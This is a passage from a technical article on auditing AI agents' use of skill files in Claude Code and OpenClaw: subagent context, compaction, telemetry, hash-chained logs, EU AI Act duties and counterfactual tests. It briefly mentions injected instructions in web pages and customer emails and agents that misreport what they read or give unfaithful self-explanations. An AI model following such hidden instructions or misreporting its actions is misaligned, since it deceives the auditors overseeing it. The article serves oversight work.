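Whether a subagent inherits a loaded skill depends on how it starts. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts with a new context, without the conversation, the skills the main agent has activated or the files it has read. The main agent writes it a message describing the task. If that message is "Refund customer 118 $150", the subagent can issue the refund without receiving the refund limit in a skill the main agent has loaded.

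A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, including any skill text still in it. A fork that starts at 10:10 has the refund skill as the main agent loaded it, while one that starts at 10:25 has only what remained of it after compaction. In current versions of Claude Code, the model can start a fork without the user asking, so the reviewer has to find out which kind of subagent acted.

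A subagent's definition can list skills to preload, but their text may not all have been loaded. Claude Code skips any skill that is missing or disabled and records a warning only in its debug log. It also inserts only the first 32 skills on the list. If someone edits the definition during a session, the next subagent usually starts with the new version, so the file a reviewer finds later may differ from the version an earlier subagent used.

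Anthropic suggests that most project rules don't need to reach a subagent, because the main agent still has them when it reads the subagent's results. That works for research or a draft, but not for a refund, because the money is already gone by the time the main agent reads the report. A rule for an action like that has to be in the subagent's own context or, better, in a hook, because hooks in Claude Code's general settings also apply to subagents.

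#### Files that the agent opens directly

An agent can read a skill's instructions by opening SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. A reviewer who searches the trace only for skill activations will then wrongly conclude that the model never received them. "Loaded" should therefore cover instructions that reach the context by any route.

How a skill was loaded also affects what happens to it after compaction. Claude Code restores activated skills as skills, but it treats a SKILL.md that the model merely read like any other file, and it restores at most five files. The most recently modified files have priority, so a skill that nobody has edited for months is among the least likely to return. Anthropic says that if a file has more than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its location.

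Reading the file again can also change the version. Suppose the agent opened the refund skill as a file at 10:01, before the colleague saved version 2 over it. Compaction at 10:20 could then replace version 1 with version 2, even though the agent never asked for the skill again. The same can happen to a supporting file such as a policy FAQ. In Claude Code, a hook for configuration changes can log when skill files are edited during a session, so the reviewer can see the time of each edit, or block the edits from taking effect.

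#### Overridden and missing skills

Yan and colleagues found that models often read skills that the harness had removed from the list. The instructions in such a skill were present and may have shaped the action. The harness's choice of which skill to list also doesn't settle which one was governing. If an employee's old personal copy replaces the finance department's refund skill in Claude Code, company policy may still require the finance department's version. In that case, a model that read the unlisted finance version would have read the correct skill.

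The refund skill's limit applied even if the agent never loaded the skill. An $80 refund would have complied only by luck. The reviewer should record both that the refund complied and that the skill wasn't loaded, because the same agent may exceed the limit with a $150 refund next time. The deployer is still at fault for the missing skill, because the deployer is responsible for getting the rule to the agent.

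### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

The answers to some of these questions cannot be recovered for a real product. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. They read its source code, then installed it on a virtual machine and performed a series of actions, saving a copy of the disk after each one. They compared successive copies to identify the files that each action had changed.

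OpenClaw keeps most of its data in one hidden folder and its runtime logs in another. These records are the most useful for establishing what the agent had to work with at a given time:

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills snapshot in sessions.json | The available skills, the location of each SKILL.md and the text about them that the model received | Doesn't show which skill texts were in the context at a later action |
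| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls and results, changes of model, and points of compaction | Misses edits that people make outside the agent |
| Backups of the settings file | The approximate settings at an earlier time | Each backup covers one moment |
| Report on the system prompt | The names and lengths of the files that the harness inserted | May be missing or show only the latest state |
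| Runtime logs | The tools that the model could call | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

If the refund agent ran on OpenClaw, an investigator could work through these records in order:

1. The skills snapshot shows whether the model had the refund skill on its list.
2. If the agent opened SKILL.md with its file-reading tool at 10:04, the transcript contains the text it received. This is better evidence than the file on disk, which someone may have edited since.
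3. The most recent settings backup from before 10:31 gives the likely settings at the time of the refund.
4. A compaction entry at 10:20 warns the investigator that the text from 10:04 may no longer have been in the context.

Deleting a session doesn't necessarily destroy this evidence, because OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index but leaves it on the disk.

The investigator still couldn't confirm what was in the model's context at 10:31, because OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the context it assembles for each model call. The transcript also doesn't record a colleague's edit to the skill at 10:02, although it would include the new text if the agent read the file afterwards. If the agent never opened the old version, the investigator would have to get its text from a backup or a version history outside OpenClaw.

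Other gaps make it harder to explain an action. OpenClaw doesn't explicitly log which capabilities were available at a given time. Its logs contain lists of tools, but these aren't linked to sessions, so an investigator has to match the two by time. The model's reasoning is only partly visible, because OpenClaw saves whatever the provider returns, and several providers return a summary.

Repeating the request wouldn't fill these gaps. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties, depending on the context the model received. Even after they fixed every variable they controlled, its behavior varied between runs. Repeating the refund could therefore show that the agent might have acted this way with a given set of instructions, but not that it had those instructions at the time of the original refund.

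Their results come from one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so the names and contents of the files may already differ. They also examined only the disk. A copy of the computer's memory from the time of the incident might contain more of the missing context, but an investigator who arrives the next day is unlikely to have one.

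## What logs record and what an audit needs

Claude Code can send a running record of its activity to a system the deployer controls, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on whatever files remain on the user's computer, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw. The export uses OpenTelemetry, a shared standard for reporting what software is doing. Anthropic describes the exported events as the audit data source for Claude Code.

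The export is off by default. A project's settings file can't turn it on, but can turn parts of it off unless an administrator has fixed those settings. A deployer who depends on the exported events should configure the export in the administrator's settings, where neither a project nor an individual developer can override it.

### The skill event

Claude Code exports an event each time someone or something invokes a skill. If the refund agent loads its skill at 10:04, the main fields might look like this:

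```
event.name:          skill_activated
event.timestamp:     2026-11-12T10:04:12Z
session.id:          8f2c
user.email:          dana@example.com
skill.name:          custom_skill
invocation_trigger:  claude-proactive
skill.source:        projectSettings
```

The trigger field shows whether the user typed the skill's name, the model chose the skill, or another skill called it. The source field shows where the file came from. If an employee's personal copy had replaced the team's version, the field should contain "userSettings" instead of "projectSettings".

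The name in this example is a placeholder. Claude Code replaces the names of user-written skills and third-party plugin skills with "custom_skill" unless the deployer turns on the OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS setting. By default, an auditor learns from this event that the agent loaded a custom skill, but not which one.

The event has no field for a version or a content hash, even with that setting on. If a colleague had edited the refund skill at 10:02, the 10:04 event would not show the edit. Claude Code can already export a hash of an administrator's settings, which lets a company check that its machines follow the same policy, so adding a hash for skills looks feasible.

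Several other events help to fill in the picture:

| Event | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin loaded | Each plugin enabled at the start of the session, sometimes with a version | The names and contents of the plugin's skills |
| Model request | The model and the active skill | Whether the skill's text was in the context |
| Compaction | When it happened and how far the context shrank | Which skills lost text |
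| Tool decision | Whether a tool call went ahead, and whether a person, a hook or the settings decided | Which setting applied, if the decision was automatic |

The plugin event includes a version only if the plugin's author declared one and Claude Code isn't hiding the plugin's name. Claude Code computes the event's plugin_id_hash field from the plugin's name and the marketplace it came from, not from the plugin's contents, so the hash stays the same when the plugin's skills change.

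The model-request event shows the names of user-written skills by default, although the skill event hides them. An auditor can often match the two events by session and time. But the skill name on a request doesn't reliably show what the model received. According to Anthropic, a subagent inherits the name from the agent that started it, even if it doesn't receive the skill's text. If a subagent issues a refund, its requests could therefore carry the name of a skill whose spending limit it never received.

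### Skill text that arrives by other routes

The skill event covers two routes, a call to the Skill tool and a command typed by the user. Instructions can reach the context in other ways, and these leave different traces:

| Route | What the telemetry shows |
|---|---|
| The model opens SKILL.md with its file-reading tool | A file-reading call, with the path if the deployer logs tool details |
| The model prints the file with a shell command | A shell call, with the command if the deployer logs tool details |
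| The user mentions the file with an @ sign | A successful mention of a file, but not its path |
| The harness preloads the skill into a subagent | Neither of the two documented triggers for the skill event |

Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an older copy of the telemetry documentation, lists the file path among the details of a file-reading call. An auditor should search for paths ending in SKILL.md as well as for skill events, because models often opened the files of replaced skills in Yan and colleagues' tests.

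For a file mentioned with an @ sign, the path appears only in the user's prompt, which Claude Code doesn't export by default.

Another setting adds the output of certain tools to the traces, up to 60 KB per item by default, which is enough for a skill of the recommended length. Anthropic's list of covered tools doesn't include the Skill tool. The setting can therefore capture a skill's text when the model reads SKILL.md as an ordinary file, but not when the model activates the skill as intended, through the Skill tool.

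### Recording the version with hooks

A deployer can use hooks to record some of what the events omit. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a hook that runs whenever a CLAUDE.md or rules file enters the context. The hook receives the file's path and the reason it was loaded, such as a reload after compaction. An auditor would want the same information about skills, but this hook doesn't cover them.

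The hook for configuration changes covers edits to a project's skill files, but it receives only the file's path, not a hash. The deployer's script can compute the hash and save a copy of the new file.

To record the version at the moment of loading, a deployer needs two hooks. The hook that runs before tool calls catches skills that the model activates, but it misses those a user activates by typing a command. A separate hook runs when Claude Code expands a typed command. A script attached to both could do the following:

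1. Find the skill's folder and compute a hash of its files.
2. Write the hash, the session and the time to a log that the agent can't edit.
3. Save a copy of the folder if the hash is new.
4. Block the skill if its hash isn't on the list of approved versions.

This records what was on disk just before loading. The model may receive different text, because any shell commands in the skill run after the hook. For a typed command, the script receives the skill's name and source type but not its folder, so it also has to apply Claude Code's rules for skills with the same name.

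### Storing the full request

The most complete logging option saves every request that Claude Code sends to the model, a kind of record that OpenClaw doesn't keep. Each request contains the system prompt, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, so an auditor can check whether the refund skill was on the list, whether its text had been loaded, and whether the $100 limit was still in the context after compaction.

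The option has two modes. In the first, Claude Code sends the request as an event and truncates it at 60 KB by default, which is about 15,000 tokens of English. A long session is many times larger than that, so truncation could remove the skill. In the second, Claude Code writes the whole request to a file and sends only the file's location. Current versions also keep an index that links each response to its request and to the matching message in the transcript. The second mode is better for a deployer who wants evidence about skills.

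Even a complete request doesn't include a skill's version, so the auditor has to compare the skill's text in the request with saved copies. The request also leaves out the code of scripts such as validate.py, and Claude Code always removes extended thinking, the reasoning the model produces before it answers.

### Anthropic's API and other products

Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API have to log skill use themselves. Anthropic says its Skills API offers no usage analytics and advises administrators to log which skills each request includes. That log shows which skills were available but not which ones the model used, so the company's software also has to save the tool calls that opened skill files.

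Auditors of other products should look for different records depending on how each product loads skills. In Microsoft's software, a log of tool calls with their arguments should show each call to load_skill. Gemini CLI asks for permission to load a skill, so the harness can record both the skill and the approval at that point. In a product where the model opens the file itself, a load looks like any other file access in the log.

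A common format would make these records easier to compare. OpenTelemetry defines shared naming conventions for generative AI. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that records in this format include times, component roles and tool call IDs, but not what compaction removed or how often the agent used an approval.

Skill names don't seem to be part of the common format. Anthropic's documentation marks the fields in Claude Code's traces that follow the format, such as the model's name and the tool call's ID, but doesn't mark the field for the skill's name. A deployer who runs agents from several companies will probably have to translate their skill records into one format.

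### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion. They describe the conclusion as a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* is who or what was responsible, and *σ* is the protection against changes to the record. Each part depends on a different condition. The table applies these conditions to Claude Code's telemetry, first with the default events and then with tool details and full requests switched on.

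| Condition | Auditor's question | Default events | With the detailed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Partly met: the events show that a tool ran, but not its arguments | Mostly met: the arguments are available, though Claude Code shortens long ones |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Partly met: the events include approvals, refusals, compaction and finished subagents | Mostly met: the requests show what the model received |
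| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | Rarely met | Met for many simple rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Partly met: the events usually identify the user | Partly met: they add skill and tool names, but not who wrote or approved the skill |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Not met by the events themselves | Not met by the events themselves |

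Suppose refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. By default, the auditor would see that the agent called an outside tool and that the settings allowed the call, but not the refund amount. Nian and colleagues would say that the record covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable. With tool details switched on, the auditor can see the amount and check it against the rule.

Identifying the responsible person can also be difficult. When a user has signed in with a Claude account, Anthropic attaches that account to each event. If the agent connects with an API key, the events contain only an installation ID and a session ID unless the deployer adds the user's identity. In shared Slack channels, Claude works under the organisation's identity, so the events don't reliably show who made the request.

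The events fail the last condition because they have no signature and no link to the previous event. They have a sequence number, but it restarts when Claude Code restarts, so a missing number isn't reliable evidence of a deletion. The system that stores the events has to protect them.

#### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditor can find that an action complied with a rule, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and none of the relevant entries contains it, an auditor can't determine whether the action complied, however many entries there are.

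Suppose an auditor needs to check whether an agent used the approved version of the refund skill, as a rule requires. Skill events can't show this, however many are logged, because they contain neither a version nor a hash. A single stored request might show it, because the auditor could compare the skill text in it with the approved file.

The result covers only rules that a program can check, so it doesn't help with instructions that require judgment, such as reading the policy FAQ "if the answer is not obvious". Nian and colleagues also haven't fully audited a deployed system and don't say how high a system should score on each condition, so their framework is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

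#### Do ordinary logs suffice?

Many companies already record their agents' activity on monitoring dashboards, but an audit needs more. Shah and Kathrotia compared several kinds of record on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. The faults included instructions hidden in a web page, a user's constraint lost in compaction, and an old approval the agent reused.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
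|---|---|---|---|
| Events in OpenTelemetry's AI format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

In one study, the record tracks every piece of text that enters or leaves the context and where that text came from. Removing the information about origins reduced the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%.

The test favours the record's design, since the same researchers built the record, the software and the faults, and chose faults that the record was meant to expose. The test is still good evidence that a log of tool calls can't explain a failure that began in the context. None of the faults involved a missing or outdated skill, so the test doesn't show how well the record would work for those.

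### A minimal record for each action

A deployer doesn't need to keep everything to answer the main questions about skills. Shah and Kathrotia's record includes the session, the time, the acting component, any approval, hashes of the text involved and a link to the previous record. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that organisations should treat prompts and settings as versioned items, and record approvals alongside technical events. Adapted to an agent with skills, a record for the $150 refund might look like this (the values are invented, and real hashes are much longer):

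```
record:       4127
session:      8f2c, main agent, for dana@example.com
model call:   10:30:58
action:       10:31:07, refund $150 to customer 118
listed:       refund, expense-report, travel-claims
loaded:       refund, hash 91d4, at 10:04:12
in context:   refund, first 5,000 tokens of 8,000
model:        claude-sonnet-5
harness:      Claude Code 2.1.296
full context: request-c07a.json, hash c07a
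approval:     automatic, rule "refunds up to $200"
previous:     hash 3e88
```

The skill lines in the log distinguish errors that would otherwise look alike. If the refund skill were missing from the "listed" line, the harness would have failed to offer it. If it were listed but not loaded, the model would have failed to choose it. In this example, the model loaded the skill, but compaction then cut the end of its text, which contained the $100 limit.

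The log entry for each approval has to identify the rule that allowed the action. Claude Code's own event gives "config" as the source of many automatic decisions, whether the rule was a company policy, a user's saved permission or one of several other cases. An auditor would want to know which it was, because a manager's decision is a very different kind of approval from an employee clicking "don't ask again".

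The harness, not the model, should write a record for every action that has consequences, because a model can misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness should do this even when the agent hasn't loaded a skill, since otherwise a missed load leaves no trace. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend keeping the records in a store that the agent can't modify.

This record shows which version of a skill the agent used, but an auditor also needs to know which version it should have used. Ojewale and colleagues describe a fictional bank that is investigating a complaint about its mortgage assistant and needs to know which prompts were active and who approved them. That information is often scattered across build logs, settings files and emails. To avoid this, a deployer can log each approval of a skill with the skill's hash, the reviewer's name and the date from which the approval applies. The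 auditor can then look up hash 91d4 and see whether it was the approved version at 10:31.

### Hash chaining

Someone who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log afterwards. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by including the hash of each record in the next one:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record *i*, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the previous record, ∥ means concatenation, and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes the refund in record 4127 from $150 to $50, the hash of that record changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 4128.

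A person with full control of the log could recalculate the hash of every later record as well. They could also delete the last ten records, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The deployer can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the team, or by signing the records with a key that the log's operators don't have. Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a scale:

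| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change the log unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the log without trusting the system that wrote it |

#### What it costs

Hash chaining takes little time or storage. Shah and Kathrotia measured 20,000 records of eight types. For seven of the types, the median time to write a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds. Compaction records took 81.6 microseconds because the software also compared the text before and after compaction. The records averaged 524 bytes. Another system they cite needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

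Nian and colleagues report a much higher figure, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. In that time, before the call runs, the software extracts the arguments, sends them to a separate service, looks for signs of an attack, applies the company's rules, and writes a signed and chained record. The checks probably account for nearly all of the time. Even so, 8.3 milliseconds is less than 1% of a one-second model call, and many model calls take longer.

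Both groups measured their own software, so a deployer may see different figures. But the gap between microseconds and seconds is wide enough that speed isn't a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

A chain protects only what the harness writes into it. If the agent reads a skill in a way the harness doesn't log, the record will be incomplete even if the chain is intact. Shah and Kathrotia also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness.

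### Privacy, storage and secrecy

The argument for keeping every request is that an auditor can't know in advance which part will matter. A minimal record shows that part of the refund skill was in the context, but only the full context would reveal whether the agent instead followed an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

The argument against is partly about volume, because each request repeats the whole conversation. Suppose a session has 50 model calls with an average context of 50,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token:

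$$50 \times 50{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 10 \text{ megabytes}$$

Fifty minimal records of 524 bytes take up about 26 kilobytes. For 10,000 sessions a day, that comes to about 260 megabytes, compared with 100 gigabytes for logging every request in full. Storing each message once and listing which messages each request contains would remove most of the repetition in the full logs. The text of a session whose context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens would then take up about 400 kilobytes. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, which Shah and Kathrotia estimate at hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand steps.

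Privacy is the harder problem, because full requests can contain customers' names, medical details, passwords and anything else the agent has read. Anthropic therefore hides prompts, tool arguments and file contents by default. But the setting that reveals the names of custom skills in the skill event also reveals shell commands and tool arguments. A company that wants only the names has to filter out the rest before it stores the events, or take the names from the model-request events.

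Replacing text with a hash doesn't always hide it. Someone who knows that a field contains a refund amount can compute the hash of every likely amount and look for a match. Anthropic says the hash of an administrator's settings is exported only on request because someone could similarly guess a short policy. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. But an outside auditor then needs the key, or has to trust someone who has it.

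A company may also want to keep its skills secret, because they describe how it prices products or detects fraud. It can give an auditor the hashes first and show the text of a skill only if a dispute depends on what the skill says. The auditor can then confirm that the text matches the hash recorded at the time.

The best compromise is probably to keep each kind of data for a different period. A library has relatively few skill versions, and they rarely contain personal data, so the deployer can keep all of them. The deployer can keep the chained records for as long as someone might dispute an action, and store the full requests, encrypted, for a shorter time. Deleting a request doesn't break the chain, because the record contains only the request's hash. After the deletion, an auditor could still establish which skill text was in the context, but not what else was there.

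Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit. A deployer can test the measures it chose by checking whether the record they leave would have explained a past incident.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that uses skills to rank applicants would probably count as high-risk, though one that files expenses or issues refunds probably would not.

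Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article doesn't mention prompts, skills or content hashes. A provider could argue that a log without skill versions is enough, but it would then be hard to show whether an edited skill had changed how the system works.

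Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, to keep its logs. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

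These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A deployer who plans to rely on Claude Code's transcripts will need to change the retention setting before then. By default, Claude Code deletes them from the user's computer after 30 days, while the Act's usual minimum is six months.

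## Showing that an instruction influenced an action

A good log can show that the expense skill was in the context when the agent ran validate.py, but this doesn't prove that the skill caused the action, because the model might have run the script anyway. Similarly, *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that solves a task with a skill present might also have solved it without the skill.

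Suppose two companies use the same expense skill with different models. In both, the trace shows the agent loading the skill, running validate.py and filing the claim. The invented rates come from the earlier expense example:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims validated with the skill loaded | 95% | 95% |
| Claims validated without it | 90% | 30% |
| Share of validated claims that depended on the skill | 5–11% | 68–74% |

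The last row follows from the other two. Out of 100 claims, Company B's agent validates 95 with the skill and 30 without it, so at least 65 of the 95 depended on the skill. At most 70 did, because the agent leaves only 70 unvalidated without the skill. If $p_1$ is the rate with the skill and $p_0$ the lower rate without it,

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{share that depended on the skill} \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

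The skill mattered for most of Company B's validated claims but few of Company A's, even though the traces look the same. A reviewer has to use other runs to find out how often claims are validated without the skill.

### Comparing traces with and without a skill

Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed a method for this comparison and published it in May 2026 as *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*. It takes two runs of the same model on the same task, one with a skill and one without, and works as follows:

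1. Software converts each trace into a list of events: reading, writing, searching, running a command and reasoning.
2. It divides each list into phases, such as exploring the files, writing code, testing and fixing errors.
3. It matches the phases of the two runs, then matches the steps within them by the similarity of the model's written reasoning.
4. It records a difference wherever matched steps act on different files, write different content or get different results, or where only one run takes an action. A separate search finds files that only the agent with the skill wrote to.
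5. Fixed rules compare each difference with the skill's text and assign any of five labels that apply.

| Label | What the agent with the skill did | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | Followed steps from the skill that the other run lacked | 0.2 |
| Edge-case prompting | Added a safeguard that the skill lists | 3.8 |
| Redundant exploration | Did extra work but reached nearly the same result | 0.9 |
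| Surface anchoring | Copied text from the skill that didn't fit the project | 3.8 |
| Concept bleed | Added content that the task didn't request | 2.0 |

Zhou and colleagues count scaffolding and edge-case prompting as helpful, and anchoring and concept bleed as harmful. They applied the method to 49 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The skills raised the share of tests passed by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, and did not change it on 45 of the tasks. But the traces contained 696 differences, and the rules assigned 522 labels to them.

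Test results missed so much partly because the agent passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the tasks without a skill. A skill can also help and harm at the same time. With a skill for writing safer shell scripts, the agent passed 91% of the tests instead of 73%, but the rules found ten instances of copied text that didn't fit.

The labels missed the one task that went worse with a skill. The skill, for writing prompts, ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it went on to check its work. With the skill, the share of tests passed fell from 100% to 80%, and none of the nine differences received a label. Zhou and colleagues also haven't compared the labels with human judgments, so a reviewer should use the labels to find passages worth reading.

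Copied text is the most persuasive evidence the method produces. Surface anchoring requires a sequence of at least three words or symbols that appears in the skill and in the agent's output, but not in the run without the skill. If the expense skill tells the agent to put an unusual code in each claim's notes, and the code appears there, the skill almost certainly influenced the notes, though the agent might have validated the claim without it.

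### Why a single pair of runs is not enough

Zhou and colleagues ran each task once with the skill and once without it. Agents vary between identical runs, so some of the 696 differences would probably have appeared between two runs without a skill. They didn't compare two such runs, and they call their results a descriptive contrast, not an estimate of cause and effect.

A single pair can easily mislead a reviewer. Suppose a skill has no effect and the agent validates 60% of claims either way. The chance that only the run with the skill validates the claim is

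$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

or 24%, and there is the same chance that only the run without it does. Nearly half of all pairs would therefore suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

Repeated runs solve this problem, but smaller effects require more of them. Twenty runs of each kind would clearly separate Company B's rates of 95% and 30%. Company A would need more than 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

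The runs must also be comparable. *SkillJuror* (2026) describes a test system that starts every trial from the same saved state and changes only the skill. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reports five runs per task for each set of skills, including runs in which the agent never opened a skill. Some of its runs without skills came from an earlier period, so the provider might have changed the model in between. A reviewer can reduce that risk by alternating runs with and without the skill.

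To test whether one instruction, such as the $100 limit in the refund skill, influenced an action, the reviewer should delete only that line and keep the rest of the library as it was at the time of the action. Removing the whole skill would test all of its instructions at once. The rest of the library matters because a skill's effect can depend on which other skills are present. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) estimates each skill's effect by hiding skills at random, because a skill can be harmless alone but harmful beside another that performs the same check.

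If the deployer has stored full requests, the reviewer can restart the agent from the actual session instead of testing it on a similar task. Suppose the agent loaded the refund skill at 10:04 and wrote at 10:06 that refunds above $100 need approval. The reviewer should restart the agent from just before 10:04, many times with the original skill and many times with the limit deleted. If the reviewer instead deleted the limit from the skill's text in a request from 10:30, the agent's own note about it would remain in the context. These runs are possible only while the same model is available.

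### Procedures that the agent fetches by search

Cho and Park, whose paired tests showed that loading a skill can make a model's answers worse, proposed a measure of this effect in September 2026. It covers only the problems on which the model fetched a skill:

$$\text{RAE} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

RAE stands for "retrieval-invoked actual-use effect". *n* is the number of problems on which the model fetched a skill, *b* is how many of those it solved only with the search tool, and *c* is how many of those it solved only without the tool.

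On one sample of 80 coding problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 fetched skills for 78. It solved 1 of those 78 only with the tool and 19 only without it, for an RAE of −23.1 percentage points. On another benchmark, Qwen3-235B solved 13 of 71 problems only with the tool and 2 only without it, for an RAE of +15.5 points.

Comparing these problems with the ones where the model fetched nothing can mislead, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results showed. For DeepSeek's 80 problems, that comparison gave a benefit of 46.2 points, but it relied on only two problems where the model fetched nothing. Across four sets of coding problems, the comparison and RAE pointed in opposite directions in 17 of 52 cases.

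Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 judge how two models had used the skills they fetched:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after fetching a skill | 233 | 196 |
| Used the skill appropriately | 38% | 13% |
| Showed no clear sign of using it | 55% | 78% |
| Misapplied it or had a similar problem | 6% | 9% |

Human reviewers checked 50 of the harmful cases and agreed with GPT-5.5 in 84% of them on whether the model had used the skill at all, but they agreed less on the finer categories. These models did not rely on most of the skills they fetched, so an auditor cannot assume that a model used a skill because it fetched it.

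Most of the harm also came from answers that seemed to ignore the skill. Among the cases where a model succeeded only without the search tool, GPT-5.5 classified 64% of DeepSeek's answers as ignoring the skill and 7% as misapplying it, compared with 73% and 13% of Gemini's. Chance probably explains some of these cases, since each comparison used a single pair of runs. The added text may also have hurt performance regardless of its content. When Cho and Park replaced the skills with uninformative filler, RAE was still −10.2 points for DeepSeek and −5.0 for Gemini, compared with −15.9 and −17.9 with real skills. The filler runs covered fewer distinct problems, so the difference between filler and real skills is uncertain. A reviewer who removes an instruction should still try replacing it with filler of the same length, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of a longer context.

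RAE can also be high for a skill that has no effect, as *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) illustrates with a coin toss. To adapt the example to the expense agent, suppose the skill has no effect and half of all runs happen to be careful. In careful runs the agent validates the claim and also opens the skill if it is available, and in careless runs it does neither. The agent then validates the claim in every run where it opened the skill, but in only half of the separate runs without the skill, so RAE would be 50 points. Cho and Park acknowledge that RAE isn't an unbiased estimate of cause and effect, because the agent's own behaviour determines which problems count. A reviewer can avoid this bias by deciding which runs load the skill.

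### When the agent loaded no skill

The same method can show whether failing to load a skill mattered. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) describes tests that start from two identical copies of a task, one with the skill loaded by an explicit command and one without it. If the refund agent paid $150 without opening the refund skill or asking for approval, a reviewer could rerun the session several times from just before the decision, loading the skill by command in half of the runs. If the agent usually asks for approval with the skill and rarely without it, the failure to load it probably affected the original decision.

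At the invented rates, Company B's agent leaves 70 of 100 claims unvalidated without the skill and 5 with it, so loading the skill would have prevented at least 65 of the 70 failures, or 93%. At Company A, it would have prevented at least 5 of 10. A skill can therefore account for few of an agent's successes and still prevent half of the failures that occur without it.

The result also depends on how reliably the agent follows the skill. If Company B's agent validated only 60% of claims with the skill loaded, loading it would have prevented between 43% and 86% of the failures. The deployer would then need to fix both the missed load and the agent's failure to follow the skill.

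If the test finds no difference, the omission may still have mattered. *SWE-Skills-Bench* calls a skill "ineffective" when ten test requirements show no reliable effect, but warns that the true effect may not be zero.

### The agent's own account

Asking the agent why it acted takes much less compute than running it hundreds of times. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. By this definition, a reviewer can check the agent's account only by comparing decisions with and without the factor, which requires the same repeated runs.

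*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own decisions. Models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs. Asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. And a model may give a coherent but misleading reason, for example because it tends to please the user. Agents also volunteer little information about what they used. In Yan and colleagues' tests, even Claude Opus 5 named the skill it had used in only about a fifth of runs.

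These accounts still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict what it would do in a slightly different case. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses. If the agent attributes a refund to a customer's email rather than the skill, the reviewer should test the email too.

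#### Reasoning written before the action

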